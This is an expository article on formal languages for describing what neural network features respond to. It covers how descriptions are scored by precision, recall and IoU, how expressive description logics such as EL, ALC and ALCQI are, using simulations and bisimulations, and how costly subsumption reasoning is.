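# Expressivity and Tractability in Formal Languages for Explaining Model Features

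## Features, explanations and what a language has to do

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers respond to. A common method is to pick one number, collect the inputs on which it is high, and look for a description that covers those inputs and no others. The description may be an English phrase or a formula, such as "Dog AND Sofa", in a logical language.

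A formula has an exact meaning because it is either true or false for any input with known contents. The writer of a formula must first choose the language's operators. A language is more *expressive* if it can describe more patterns, but finding a formula in a more expressive language, or proving something about one, may take far more computation. A task is *tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the size of the input. Researchers in knowledge representation have argued since the 1980s over how much expressivity to give up for tractability, and anyone who explains neural networks with formulas now faces the same choice.

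### From a feature to a set

In much of machine learning, a "feature" is an input variable, such as a patient's age, but in interpretability it is something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several objects called features and describes them all as internal units on which a researcher can intervene. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, take an equally broad view, in which any scalar function of the network's input can count as a unit. A unit's value on a given input is its activation.

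The simplest feature is a single neuron. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a part that multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and passes every entry of the result through a nonlinear function. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of those entries. Convolutional networks, an older design for images, have channels instead. A channel applies one small filter at every position in an image, which yields a grid of activations. A researcher can use the grid to see where in the image the channel is active, or average it into one number per image, as *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) does.

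Neurons have a drawback: many of them respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemanticity can arise even where there are neurons enough for everything. It has nonetheless led to the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. The autoencoder encodes an activation vector h as a much longer vector

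z = σ(W h + b),

where σ is a nonlinear function, and then rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions weighted by the entries of z. In the standard version, training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the total size of the entries, so that on any one input nearly all of them are zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*. Latents tend to have a more uniform meaning than neurons, though not reliably so.

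Barez and colleagues would reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behavior. Most work on descriptions uses the word more broadly, and a latent can fail the stricter standard despite having a clear pattern of activation. The broader sense is the useful one for studying which inputs activate a unit. Determining whether the network also uses the unit requires an intervention.

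An activation is a number, while a formula is either true or false. To compare the two, researchers first choose a *probing dataset*, a collection of inputs labeled with what they contain. They run the network on it and keep the inputs for which the feature's activation falls in a chosen range. These inputs form the feature's *activation set*. The set can also consist of places within inputs. For example, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) use pairs of an image and a pixel in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*.

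The choice of threshold is partly a convention. *Network Dissection* (2017), which set the pattern for image models, uses for each channel the value that its activation exceeds at 0.5 percent of all positions in all images. Every channel therefore has an activation set of the same size, whether the thing it detects is common or rare. For neurons in language models, Feldhus and Kopf count any positive activation. Some sparse autoencoders learn a separate cutoff for each latent during training and set everything below it to zero, so no further threshold has to be chosen. Others keep only the k largest entries of z, so a latent can be set to zero on an input because other latents had higher values.

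Thresholding also discards information. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures of description quality on neurons whose function they already knew, and graded each measure from 0 to 1 by how reliably it ranked the right description above wrong ones. Correlation with the raw activations scored 0.88, while the best-known measure based on thresholded activations scored 0.81. They attribute the gap to the lost detail and to the difficulty of finding one threshold that suits every neuron. A true-or-false formula requires a threshold, so using one means accepting this moderate loss.

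### Scoring a description

The atoms of a formula are *labels*, properties such as Dog or Sofa. The *extension* of a formula is the set of things of which it is true. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret a description offered as an explanation as the claim that, for every input in the test set, the neuron is active if and only if the input belongs to the set that the description denotes. An explanation can then be wrong by covering inputs that don't activate the neuron or by missing inputs that do.

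Few descriptions meet the claim exactly, so it helps to measure how close they come. A is the activation set and E is the extension of the formula, both within the probing dataset, and |·| is the size of a set.

- Precision is |A ∩ E| / |E|, the share of the inputs covered by the formula that activate the feature.
- Recall is |A ∩ E| / |A|, the share of the activating inputs that the formula covers.
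- Intersection over union, or IoU, is |A ∩ E| / |A ∪ E|.

Oikarinen and colleagues show how the three differ by counting over six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, the pets.

| Description | Images it covers | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
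| animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" and "pet" both get perfect recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get perfect precision. Only IoU ranks "pet" above the other three. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same problem with real neurons. When they added false labels at random to correct descriptions until the extension doubled, recall did not drop for any neuron. When they instead deleted half the labels, precision fell for only 46 percent of neurons. IoU fell for 94 percent or more in both tests. This matters because people often check a description by seeing whether it fits the inputs with the highest activations, which measures only recall. Accuracy is no better, because if a feature is active at 0.5 percent of positions, a formula that is true of nothing is 99.5 percent accurate.

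Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall of descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6 percent with the best automatic scores, and still found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The automatic score used ten text excerpts per neuron, five of them with top activations. Huang and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description is "year 2000 and 2001", half of what the description covers is wrong, but ten excerpts will almost never contain "2001" because it is so rare in ordinary text.

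They also found that English can be ambiguous. They had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they remark that explanations often need explanations of their own. A formula avoids that particular ambiguity, although the person who labeled the data had to make similar decisions earlier.

An IoU of 1 means that the formula *fits*, which is to say that it is true of every positive example and of no negative one. A low IoU is harder to interpret because it has three possible explanations. The feature may follow no pattern that a person would recognize. The dataset may lack the necessary label; *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept absent from the data, however clean the match. Or the dataset may contain all the necessary labels, but the language cannot combine them into a formula that fits.

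### Where the language makes a difference

The choice of language most directly affects which behaviors a person can state. A feature may be active on one input but not on another. If no formula in the language is true of the first input and false of the second, then no formula in that language fits the feature, and a better search won't find one. A language's expressivity is the range of input sets its formulas can single out.

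*Succinctness* is a different property, and easy to confuse with expressivity. It concerns how long a formula has to be. Take ten pairs of labels and the formula

(A₁ OR B₁) AND (A₂ OR B₂) AND … AND (A₁₀ OR B₁₀),

which mentions twenty labels. Now suppose that the language permits only an OR of ANDs. It can single out the same set, but only by listing every way of choosing one label from each pair, which comes to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conjunctions of ten labels each. With negated labels allowed, ORs of ANDs can express everything that AND, OR and NOT can express in any arrangement, so the two languages are equal in expressivity and very unequal in succinctness. In practice the distinction blurs, since researchers cap the length of formulas to keep them readable. La Rosa and Gilpin give three labels as the typical maximum. Under such a cap, a set that needs a longer formula is as far out of reach as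 one that the language cannot express.

Finding a formula means searching the *hypothesis space*, the set of formulas that the search may return. This space grows quickly as labels are added. La Rosa and Gilpin count the formulas that chain distinct labels together with AND, OR and AND NOT, the usual form for compositional explanations of neurons. Five labels and a maximum length of three give 605 formulas. With the 1,198 labels of the largest dataset they use, the same maximum length gives about 15 billion, and each neuron needs a new search. These totals include many equivalent formulas, but the space is still very large without the duplicates.

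A formula that fits the probing dataset is useful only if it also holds on new inputs. In a sufficiently expressive language, such as one with AND, OR and NOT, a formula can fit the dataset perfectly by listing the positive examples one by one, as long as none has exactly the same labels as a negative example. Such a formula predicts nothing about new inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise scoring descriptions on data that wasn't used to produce them. Another defense is to prefer short formulas. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) studies a method that returns a fitting formula of minimal size whenever any fitting formula exists. Because of this preference, the method needs only a few examples to generalize. ALC is one of the description logics, a family of languages for describing objects and the relations between them. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive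 Description Logics* (2026) extends the method to more expressive description logics and keeps the guarantee, so a larger language need not generalize worse if the search tries smaller formulas first.

Finally, verification concerns all possible inputs, not only those in a dataset. It involves checking whether two descriptions are equivalent, or whether everything that satisfies the first must also satisfy the second, given background facts such as that every dog is an animal. In general, no finite set of test images can prove that the answer is yes, so verification requires reasoning about the formulas themselves. The difficulty of that reasoning depends heavily on the operators, and it need not rise and fall with the difficulty of search.

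### Complexity classes

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time; for "is there a Boolean formula with at most k labels that fits these examples?", the formula itself is the proof.
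- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" has such a proof, as when a single counterexample refutes the statement that two Boolean formulas agree on every combination of labels.
- The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times, for example "is there a shorter formula that agrees with this one on every combination of labels?"
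- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- ExpTime contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps exponential in a polynomial of the input size.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input, whatever time and memory it has.

A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it quickly, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to it. P lies inside both NP and coNP, and the later classes each contain the earlier ones, but for most of these steps nobody has proved that the larger class contains more. P and exponential time, however, are provably different, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computational Complexity Theory* notes. ExpTime-complete problems are therefore known to be intractable, whereas NP-complete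 problems are intractable only if P differs from NP, as most researchers assume. That question was still open on 28 November 2026, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it as a major unsolved problem and Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, treated an AI solution as hypothetical.

All these classes describe worst cases. A single family of difficult inputs is enough to make a problem hard, but the formulas and datasets that come from real networks may not resemble that family, and then a program can still be fast. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of pixels is polynomial, and therefore tractable by definition, but far too slow for a large image collection.

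### Five scenes

A very small dataset is enough to show the differences between languages. This example uses an imaginary feature of an image model and a probing dataset of five scenes. The labels belong to the objects in a scene. A *role* is a relation between two things. The role "contains" links each scene to its objects, and "on" links one object to another.

| Scene | What it shows | Labels of its objects | Pairs in the role "on" | Feature |
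|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a dog on a sofa | Dog, Sofa | dog on sofa | active |
| p2 | a cat on a sofa | Cat, Sofa | cat on sofa | active |
| n1 | a dog on a rug, and an empty sofa | Dog, Rug, Sofa | dog on rug | silent |
| n2 | a cat on a rug, and an empty sofa | Cat, Rug, Sofa | cat on rug | silent |
| n3 | a cushion on a sofa | Cushion, Sofa | cushion on sofa | silent |

The activation set is {p1, p2}. A formula fits if it is true of those two scenes and false of n1, n2 and n3.

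## What each language can say

The simplest description of a feature is a single label, which counts as true of a scene if some object in the scene has it. No single label fits the five scenes. Sofa has the best IoU, 2/5, but it is true of all five scenes and so doesn't distinguish between them.

AND can be used to describe things that occur together. The extension of "Dog AND Sofa" is the intersection of the extensions of Dog and Sofa. But a conjunction that is true of both p1 and p2 can use only the labels they share. Their only shared label is Sofa, which is also true of the silent scenes, so no positive conjunction fits. More generally, if one scene has all of another's labels, every positive conjunction that is true of the second scene is also true of the first. For example, p1 has the labels Dog and Sofa, and n1 has both of these as well as Rug, so no positive conjunction can be true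 of p1 but false of n1.

OR takes the union of two extensions, and NOT takes the complement of one. A feature that is active for dogs and for cats can now be described as "Dog OR Cat". Some Boolean formulas fit the five scenes, such as "(Dog OR Cat) AND NOT Rug", but only because neither active scene has a rug. Suppose someone puts a rug on the floor of p1 and leaves the dog on the sofa. The scene then has exactly the same labels as n1, so every Boolean formula is true of both scenes or of neither, and none can express where the dog is.

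### EL: things and their relations

Position is a relation between objects, so a language needs roles to describe it. Description logics have them. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012), in *A Description Logic Primer*, trace this family back to modeling languages of the mid-1980s. One of its smallest members is EL. ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, define its formulas by the rule

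C, D ::= ⊤ | A | C AND D | ∃r.C

Here A is any label, r is any role, and C and D are any formulas that the rule itself produces. The symbol ⊤ is a formula that is true of everything. (The literature writes ⊓ for AND, ⊔ for OR and ¬ for NOT, and its terms for a formula and a label are "concept" and "concept name".)

The dataset supplies a set Δ of things, in this case the five scenes and all their objects. It also supplies a subset of Δ for each label and a set of ordered pairs for each role. If the pair (d, e) belongs to the role r, then e is an *r-successor* of d. With ⟦C⟧ for the extension of C, the meanings are:

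- ⟦⊤⟧ = Δ
- ⟦C AND D⟧ = ⟦C⟧ ∩ ⟦D⟧
- ⟦∃r.C⟧ = the things that have at least one r-successor in ⟦C⟧

The formula ∃contains.(Dog AND ∃on.Sofa) can be read from the inside out. The extension of Sofa is the five sofas. The extension of ∃on.Sofa is the things on a sofa: the dog in p1, the cat in p2 and the cushion in n3. Only one of these is a dog, and only p1 contains it. The formula therefore means "a scene with a dog on a sofa". It is false of n1, where the dog is on the rug, and it would stay true of p1 if someone added a rug. This is the first language in the series that can describe how the objects in a scene are arranged.

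But the feature is also active on p2, which has no dog. A fitting formula has to be true of both p1 and p2. The *direct product* of the two scenes shows what an EL formula can express about them jointly. It consists of pairs, with one member from each scene. A pair has a label only if both members have it, and a role links two pairs only if it links their first members and their second members. The role "contains" links (p1, p2) to four pairs.

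| Pair | Labels in common | What it is on |
|---|---|---|
| (dog, cat) | none | (sofa, sofa) |
| (sofa, sofa) | Sofa | nothing |
| (dog, sofa) | none | nothing |
| (sofa, cat) | none | nothing |

All that the scenes have in common, as far as EL can express it, is that each contains a sofa and something on a sofa:

∃contains.Sofa AND ∃contains.∃on.Sofa

As ten Cate and colleagues note, the product of the positive examples gives the most specific candidate, so any EL formula true of p1 and p2 follows from it. This candidate is also true of n3, where a cushion is on a sofa, so no EL formula over these labels fits the five scenes.

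The same argument works for any two things d₀ and e₀ if one can match up their surroundings. A *simulation* from d₀ to e₀ is a set S of pairs that includes (d₀, e₀) and meets two conditions for every pair (d, e) in it:

1. Every label of d is also a label of e.
2. For every role r and every r-successor d′ of d, some r-successor e′ of e makes a pair (d′, e′) that is in S.

If there is a simulation from d₀ to e₀, every EL formula that is true of d₀ is true of e₀. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. Condition 1 covers the labels, condition 2 covers ∃, and AND needs no further condition. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) reports that the converse holds as long as everything has finitely many successors. In the example, S relates (p1, p2) to n3, (dog, cat) to the cushion, and (sofa, sofa) to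 the sofa in n3. The two remaining pairs have no labels and aren't on anything, so S can relate them to the cushion too.

First-order logic is the standard logic of variables and quantifiers. Lutz, Piro and Wolter (2011) prove in *Description Logic TBoxes* that a first-order formula about one thing is equivalent to an EL formula if and only if simulations and products both preserve its truth. Disjunction fails this test because products do not always preserve its truth. For example, "contains a dog or a cat" is true of p1 and of p2 but false of (p1, p2), because the pair (dog, cat) has neither label.

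### What an ontology can supply

The pair (dog, cat) has no label because the vocabulary has no word that covers both animals. An *ontology*, a set of background statements, can provide one. Take the two statements

Dog ⊑ Animal and Cat ⊑ Animal,

which mean that every dog is an animal and every cat is an animal. Now add the label Animal to each dog and cat in the scenes. The pair (dog, cat) gets this label too, and the product yields

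∃contains.(Animal AND ∃on.Sofa).

This formula fits the examples. It is true of p1 and p2, and false of n1 and n2, where the animals are on rugs, and of n3, where the thing on the sofa is a cushion.

Completing the data in this way is legitimate in general. For ontologies in a language slightly larger than EL, ten Cate and colleagues prove that an EL formula fits the examples given the ontology exactly when it fits the completed examples without the ontology. The completion can be done in polynomial time.

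So an ontology can add expressive power that the language lacks. EL has no OR, but in these scenes Animal has the same extension as "Dog OR Cat", and EL can use Animal like any other label. This works only for groupings that have a name in the ontology. If a feature is active for a dog on a sofa and a cushion on a sofa but not for a cat on a sofa, Animal doesn't help, and EL again fails to describe the feature. How well EL formulas describe a network's features therefore depends partly on the vocabulary.

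An ontology can also make two formulas equivalent. *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts* (ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki, 2024) gives one positive and seven negative examples for "Cat AND Red". Without an ontology, "Cat AND Red AND NOT Dog" fits the same examples but has a different meaning, because a cat could also be a dog. If the ontology states that no cat is a dog, the two formulas are equivalent and the examples determine a single description.

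### ALC: "or", "not" and "every"

ALC adds the rest of Boolean logic to EL, along with a second way to use a role:

- ⟦NOT C⟧ = Δ without ⟦C⟧
- ⟦C OR D⟧ = ⟦C⟧ ∪ ⟦D⟧
- ⟦∀r.C⟧ = the things all of whose r-successors are in ⟦C⟧

Now the five scenes need no ontology, because

∃contains.((Dog OR Cat) AND ∃on.Sofa)

fits them with the original labels. It is longer, however. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* measures a formula by the nodes of its syntax tree, with one node for each label, Boolean operator and quantified role. By that count the formula has size 7, against 5 for the version with Animal, and each further species would add 2.

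The new constructor ∀ can express that every animal in a scene is on a sofa:

∀contains.(NOT Animal OR ∃on.Sofa).

This is true of p1 and p2, and also of n3, which contains no animals. Krötzsch and colleagues call it a common error to forget that "every" is true when there is nothing to check. Anyone who wants to require at least one animal has to add "AND ∃contains.Animal". The formula then fits the five scenes, as the "some animal" formula does, but the two give different results for a scene with a dog on a sofa and a cat on a rug. In a similar case, ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki describe an e-bike as "Bicycle AND ∃Contains.Battery" and give three labeled examples that only this EL formula and its equivalents fit. In ALC, "Bicycle AND NOT ∃Contains.Basket" also fits them.

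Whether a formula with NOT or ∀ holds can also depend on how missing data is treated. Under a *closed world* assumption, a fact absent from the data is false, and under an *open world* assumption it is unknown. EL formulas only require things to be present, so without an ontology the choice makes no difference to them. It makes a large difference to ∀, because in an open world a list of the toys in a scene never establishes that everything in the scene is a toy. There may be objects that nobody listed. Ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki point out that ∀r.P then has no positive examples, at least without an ontology, and they avoid the problem by treating each example as a complete structure. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* also assumes a closed world. For a probing dataset, this means trusting the annotators to have recorded every relevant fact.

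### Bisimulation: the test for ALC

A simulation runs in one direction because EL formulas can only require things to be present. ALC formulas can require absence as well, so the test has to run both ways. A *bisimulation* between d₀ and e₀ is a set S of pairs that includes (d₀, e₀) and meets three conditions for every pair (d, e) in it:

1. d and e have exactly the same labels.
2. For every r-successor d′ of d, some r-successor e′ of e makes a pair (d′, e′) that is in S.
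3. For every r-successor e′ of e, some r-successor d′ of d makes a pair (d′, e′) that is in S.

Botoeva and colleagues call a simulation "half a bisimulation", but an example of theirs shows that simulations in both directions don't guarantee a bisimulation. Recast as scenes, the example has one scene that contains only a dog and another that contains a dog and an unlabeled object. There is a simulation in each direction. From the larger scene to the smaller, both objects can be matched to the dog, since the unlabeled object has no labels that the dog must share. The two scenes therefore satisfy the same EL formulas. There is no bisimulation, because the smaller scene has no object with exactly the same labels as the unlabeled object. The formula ∀contains.Dog distinguishes the two scenes, since it is true only of the smaller one.

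Bisimilar things satisfy the same ALC formulas, and the converse holds if everything has finitely many successors. Lutz and colleagues state a theorem of Johan van Benthem for ALC and its extensions. By this theorem, a first-order formula about one thing is equivalent to a formula of the description logic exactly when it has the same truth value for any two things that are bisimilar in that logic's sense. To prove that ALC can't express a property, it is enough to draw two bisimilar scenes, only one of which has it.

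The test also shows what OR adds. In the five scenes, EL can separate each active scene from each silent one. ∃contains.Dog separates p1 from n2 and n3, and ∃contains.(Dog AND ∃on.Sofa) separates it from n1. For p2, the same formulas work with Cat in place of Dog. But EL has no way to merge these into one formula. ALC can join the formulas for p1 with AND, do the same for p2, and put OR between the results. Some ALC formula therefore fits a finite set of examples whenever no positive example is bisimilar to a negative one, which a program can check in polynomial time.

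### Counting, inverse roles and numbers

A scene with one dog on a sofa is bisimilar to a scene with two dogs on a sofa. The bisimulation pairs the scenes with each other, the sofas with each other, and the single dog with both of the other dogs. Every condition holds because each dog is paired with a dog on a sofa, and the definition allows one dog to have two partners. So no ALC formula is true of one scene and false of the other.

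ALCQ removes this limit with number restrictions:

- ⟦≥n r.C⟧ = the things with at least n r-successors in ⟦C⟧
- ⟦≤n r.C⟧ = the things with at most n r-successors in ⟦C⟧

The formula ≥2 contains.(Dog AND ∃on.Sofa) is true only of the scene with two dogs. ∃r.C is the special case ≥1 r.C, and ∀r.C is the same as ≤0 r.(NOT C). The matching test is also stricter. In the version that *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* uses, for every set of r-successors of one thing there must be an equally large set of r-successors of the other, with a one-to-one matching between them inside S. The set of two dogs has no such match in the scene with one dog.

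Roles still run in one direction only. A formula evaluated at a dog can describe the sofa the dog is on, but one evaluated at a sofa can't describe what is on it. For example, no ALCQ formula separates two scenes that each contain two dogs and two sofas, where the dogs share a sofa in one scene and each have their own in the other. Every dog in one scene can be paired with every dog in the other, and every sofa with every sofa, because the numbers match, each dog is on exactly one sofa, and the sofas have no successors to compare.

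ALCQI adds the inverse r⁻ of each role, which consists of the pairs (e, d) for which (d, e) is in r. With it, a formula can describe a sofa by what is on it:

∃contains.(Sofa AND ≥2 on⁻.Dog).

This is true only where the dogs share. In the original five scenes, ∃contains.(Sofa AND NOT ∃on⁻.⊤), which means "a scene with an empty sofa", is true of n1 and n2.

Numeric comparisons bring in measured quantities such as weight, age or the share of the picture that an object fills. If f is a numeric attribute and v a fixed value, then

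- ⟦f ≥ v⟧ = the things that have a recorded value of f, where that value is at least v

and likewise for ≤. A feature that responds to large dogs could have the description ∃contains.(Dog AND (area ≥ 0.3)). An object with no recorded area satisfies neither (area ≥ 0.3) nor (area ≤ 0.3), but it does satisfy NOT (area ≥ 0.3). *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* illustrates the whole language with a formula for male elephants that weigh at least three tons or have at least two daughters. It also gives a small dataset in which (≤1 child.(height ≥ 140 cm)) separates two individuals that no ALCQI formula without numbers can separate.

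Because the value v has to be a constant, no formula can express "the dog is larger than the cat." Any one formula contains finitely many constants, so there are two different sizes that none of its constants separates. If two scenes differ only in whether the dog or the cat has the larger of these sizes, the formula has the same value on both, even though the dog is larger in only one.

A person can put inverse roles and numeric comparisons into the data instead of the language, as with the label Animal. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* does this to reduce the larger fitting problems to ALCQ. For each role, it adds a new role that holds the reversed pairs, so "on⁻" becomes an ordinary role that could be named "carries". For each attribute and each value in the data, it adds a label such as "area at least 0.3". The formulas then need only labels and forward roles.

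### Shared variables

Some patterns remain out of reach of all these logics. Consider a feature that is active when two animals in a scene look at each other. In first-order logic the description of a scene s is

there are x and y such that contains(s, x), contains(s, y), Animal(x), Animal(y), x ≠ y, looksAt(x, y) and looksAt(y, x).

The last two conditions each contain both x and y. A description logic has no variables. In first-order logic, its formula ∃r.C becomes "there is a y such that r(x, y) and C is true of y". C can describe y, but it can't refer back to that particular x. The closest attempt, Animal AND ∃looksAt.(Animal AND ∃looksAt.Animal), describes an animal that looks at a second animal that looks at a third, which may or may not be the first.

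No formula of ALCQI with numeric comparisons can express that two dogs look at each other. To see why, consider two scenes with four dogs each. In the first, the dogs form two pairs, and the dogs in each pair look at each other. In the second, they sit in a ring and each looks at the next, so no two look at each other. We can pair the scenes with each other and every dog in the first with every dog in the second. Each dog looks at exactly one dog and is looked at by exactly one dog, so labels, counts and inverse roles all agree. If the dogs are also all the same size, numeric comparisons agree too, and no formula in the language can distinguish the scenes.

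As Botoeva and colleagues describe, the underlying limitation is that plain ALC can't distinguish a structure from its *unraveling*, the tree made by treating every path through the structure as a new thing. Two dogs that look at each other unravel into an endless chain of dogs, each looking at the next, and the ring unravels into the same chain.

One remedy is again to change the data by adding a role "exchanges looks with", which lets even EL describe the feature. Another is to use first-order logic, which can distinguish any two scenes in a finite dataset unless they are exact copies, because a long enough formula can list every object in a scene with all its labels and relations.

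First-order logic and some description logics can each express things the other can't. Divroodi and Nguyen (2011), in *On Bisimulations for Description Logics*, study logics that can combine roles, including r*, which stands for any number of steps along r. The formula Dog AND ∃touches*.Sofa describes a dog connected to a sofa by a chain of touching objects of any length, which no single first-order formula can express. But these logics can't describe two animals looking at each other, because a bisimulation for the basic roles is also a bisimulation for the combined ones.

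The table below applies when the dataset doesn't already have a label or role for the pattern. EL extends positive conjunctions, not Boolean formulas, and ALC contains both EL and Boolean formulas.

| Language | What it adds | Behavior within reach | Behavior out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | A | a dog | a dog together with a sofa |
| Positive conjunctions | AND | a dog together with a sofa | a dog or a cat |
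| Boolean formulas | OR, NOT | a dog or a cat, but no rug | a dog on the sofa rather than on the rug |
| EL | labels, AND, ⊤, ∃r.C | a dog on a sofa | a dog or a cat on a sofa |
| ALC | OR, NOT, ∀r.C | every animal is on a sofa | at least two dogs on sofas |
| ALCQ | ≥n r.C, ≤n r.C | at least two dogs on sofas | two dogs on the same sofa |
| ALCQI | r⁻ | two dogs on the same sofa | a dog that fills 30 percent of the picture |
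| ALCQI with numeric comparisons | f ≥ v, f ≤ v | a dog that fills 30 percent of the picture | two animals looking at each other |
| First-order logic | variables, =, quantifiers over all things | two animals looking at each other | a dog connected to a sofa by a chain of touching objects of any length |

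## The cost of reasoning about descriptions

A researcher with formulas for several hundred features will want to compare them. Two descriptions may be equivalent, one may be a special case of another, or a description may contradict itself, so that no input can satisfy it. A probing dataset can't settle these questions. Once every dog and cat in the five scenes has the label Animal, the formulas

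∃contains.(Animal AND ∃on.Sofa) and ∃contains.((Dog OR Cat) AND ∃on.Sofa)

are true of the same scenes, p1 and p2. A sixth scene with a rabbit on a sofa would separate them.

Evaluating a formula on a dataset from the inside out is cheap, even in ALCQI. As ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki show, it takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the dataset. Reasoning is harder because it concerns every structure in which the ontology is true, and there are infinitely many. Such a structure is a *model* of the ontology. Relative to a given ontology:

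- C is *satisfiable* if it is true of something in at least one model.
- D *subsumes* C, in symbols C ⊑ D, if in every model everything that satisfies C also satisfies D.
- C and D are *equivalent* if each subsumes the other.

A test for subsumption can answer all the researcher's questions. C is a special case of D exactly when C ⊑ D, and checking whether they are equivalent takes two tests, one in each direction. C is contradictory exactly when C ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is a formula that is true of nothing. In a language with NOT, a test for satisfiability is also enough, because C ⊑ D holds exactly when "C AND NOT D" is unsatisfiable. Given Dog ⊑ Animal and Cat ⊑ Animal, the second of the two formulas above is a special case of the first. They aren't equivalent, because the rabbit satisfies the first but not the second.

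### Two frame languages

Brachman and Levesque (1984) began the study of the computational complexity of subsumption in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*. Frames, a popular way to store knowledge at the time, describe a type of thing by listing more general types and restrictions on its attributes. Brachman and Levesque built a small language, FL, from the usual frame operators and compared it with FL⁻, which lacks one of them.

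An FL⁻ formula can use labels, AND, ∀r.C and ∃r.⊤ ("has at least one r-successor"). To test whether C ⊑ D, their algorithm takes three steps:

1. Remove nested ANDs, so that each formula is a flat list of parts.
2. Merge the parts of each formula that begin with ∀ and the same role. For example, ∀r.E AND ∀r.F becomes ∀r.(E AND F).
3. Look for a match in C for every part of D. A label or ∃r.⊤ must itself occur in C. A part ∀r.E needs a part ∀r.F in C for which the same procedure finds that F ⊑ E.

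The answer is yes if every part of D has a match in C. After the merging step, each part of D can match in only one place in C, so the algorithm never has to try alternatives. It runs in O(n²) time, where n is the length of the longer formula.

FL adds one constructor, RESTR, which narrows a role to successors of a certain kind. With (r:C) for the role r narrowed to successors in C, (contains:Dog) links a scene only to its dogs, and ∀(contains:Dog).Asleep means that every dog in the scene is asleep. The addition looks harmless, since FL still has no OR and no NOT. But consider a scene that satisfies both of these formulas:

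- ∀(contains:∃carries.⊤).Red, "every object that carries something is red"
- ∀(contains:∀carries.Animal).Red, "every object that carries only animals is red"

Every object in the scene must then be red. An object that carries something is red by the first formula. An object that carries nothing is red by the second, since it counts as carrying only animals. Neither formula implies ∀contains.Red without the other, so a part-by-part comparison misses the subsumption. A correct algorithm has to consider two cases for each object because ∀(r:C).D is equivalent to ∀r.(NOT C OR D). RESTR therefore introduces negation and disjunction implicitly.

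Brachman and Levesque use this to translate Boolean logic into FL. For every Boolean sentence α written as an AND of ORs, they construct an FL formula π(α) about the successors of a thing. Apart from some auxiliary labels, each successor stands for one way of making the letters of α true or false, and π(α) requires every successor to make α true. So α implies β exactly when π(α) ⊑ π(β). A fast subsumption test for FL would therefore be a fast test for Boolean implication, which is coNP-complete. They state that subsumption in FL is also coNP-complete, but this turned out to be too low. *The Complexity of Concept Languages* (Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues, 1995) classifies it as PSPACE-complete.

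The 1984 paper calls the jump from FL⁻ to FL a "computational cliff" and warns against trusting intuition about where such cliffs are. In its other example, Brachman and Levesque extended FL⁻ with "at least n" and chains of roles, enough to describe a person with at least two grandchildren, but subsumption stayed polynomial.

### Definitions and ontologies

The results so far compare two formulas with no background knowledge. Even a harmless kind of ontology, a list of abbreviations, can change the cost. FL₀ is FL⁻ without ∃r.⊤, so its only constructors are AND and ∀. Take the definitions

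A₀ = ∀r.A₁ AND ∀s.A₁, A₁ = ∀r.A₂ AND ∀s.A₂, and so on up to A₁₉ = ∀r.A₂₀ AND ∀s.A₂₀.

None of the twenty short definitions refers back to itself, but replacing each abbreviation in A₀ with its definition doubles the number of copies at every step and ends with 2²⁰, or about a million, copies of A₂₀. Bernhard Nebel proved in 1990 that subsumption in FL₀ with such definitions is coNP-hard, so no method avoids the problem in general. Nebel (1988) had already concluded that reasoning is intractable for any system with a non-trivial description language. Donini and colleagues accept the coNP-hardness result but report that definitions with this kind of expansion do not occur in practice.

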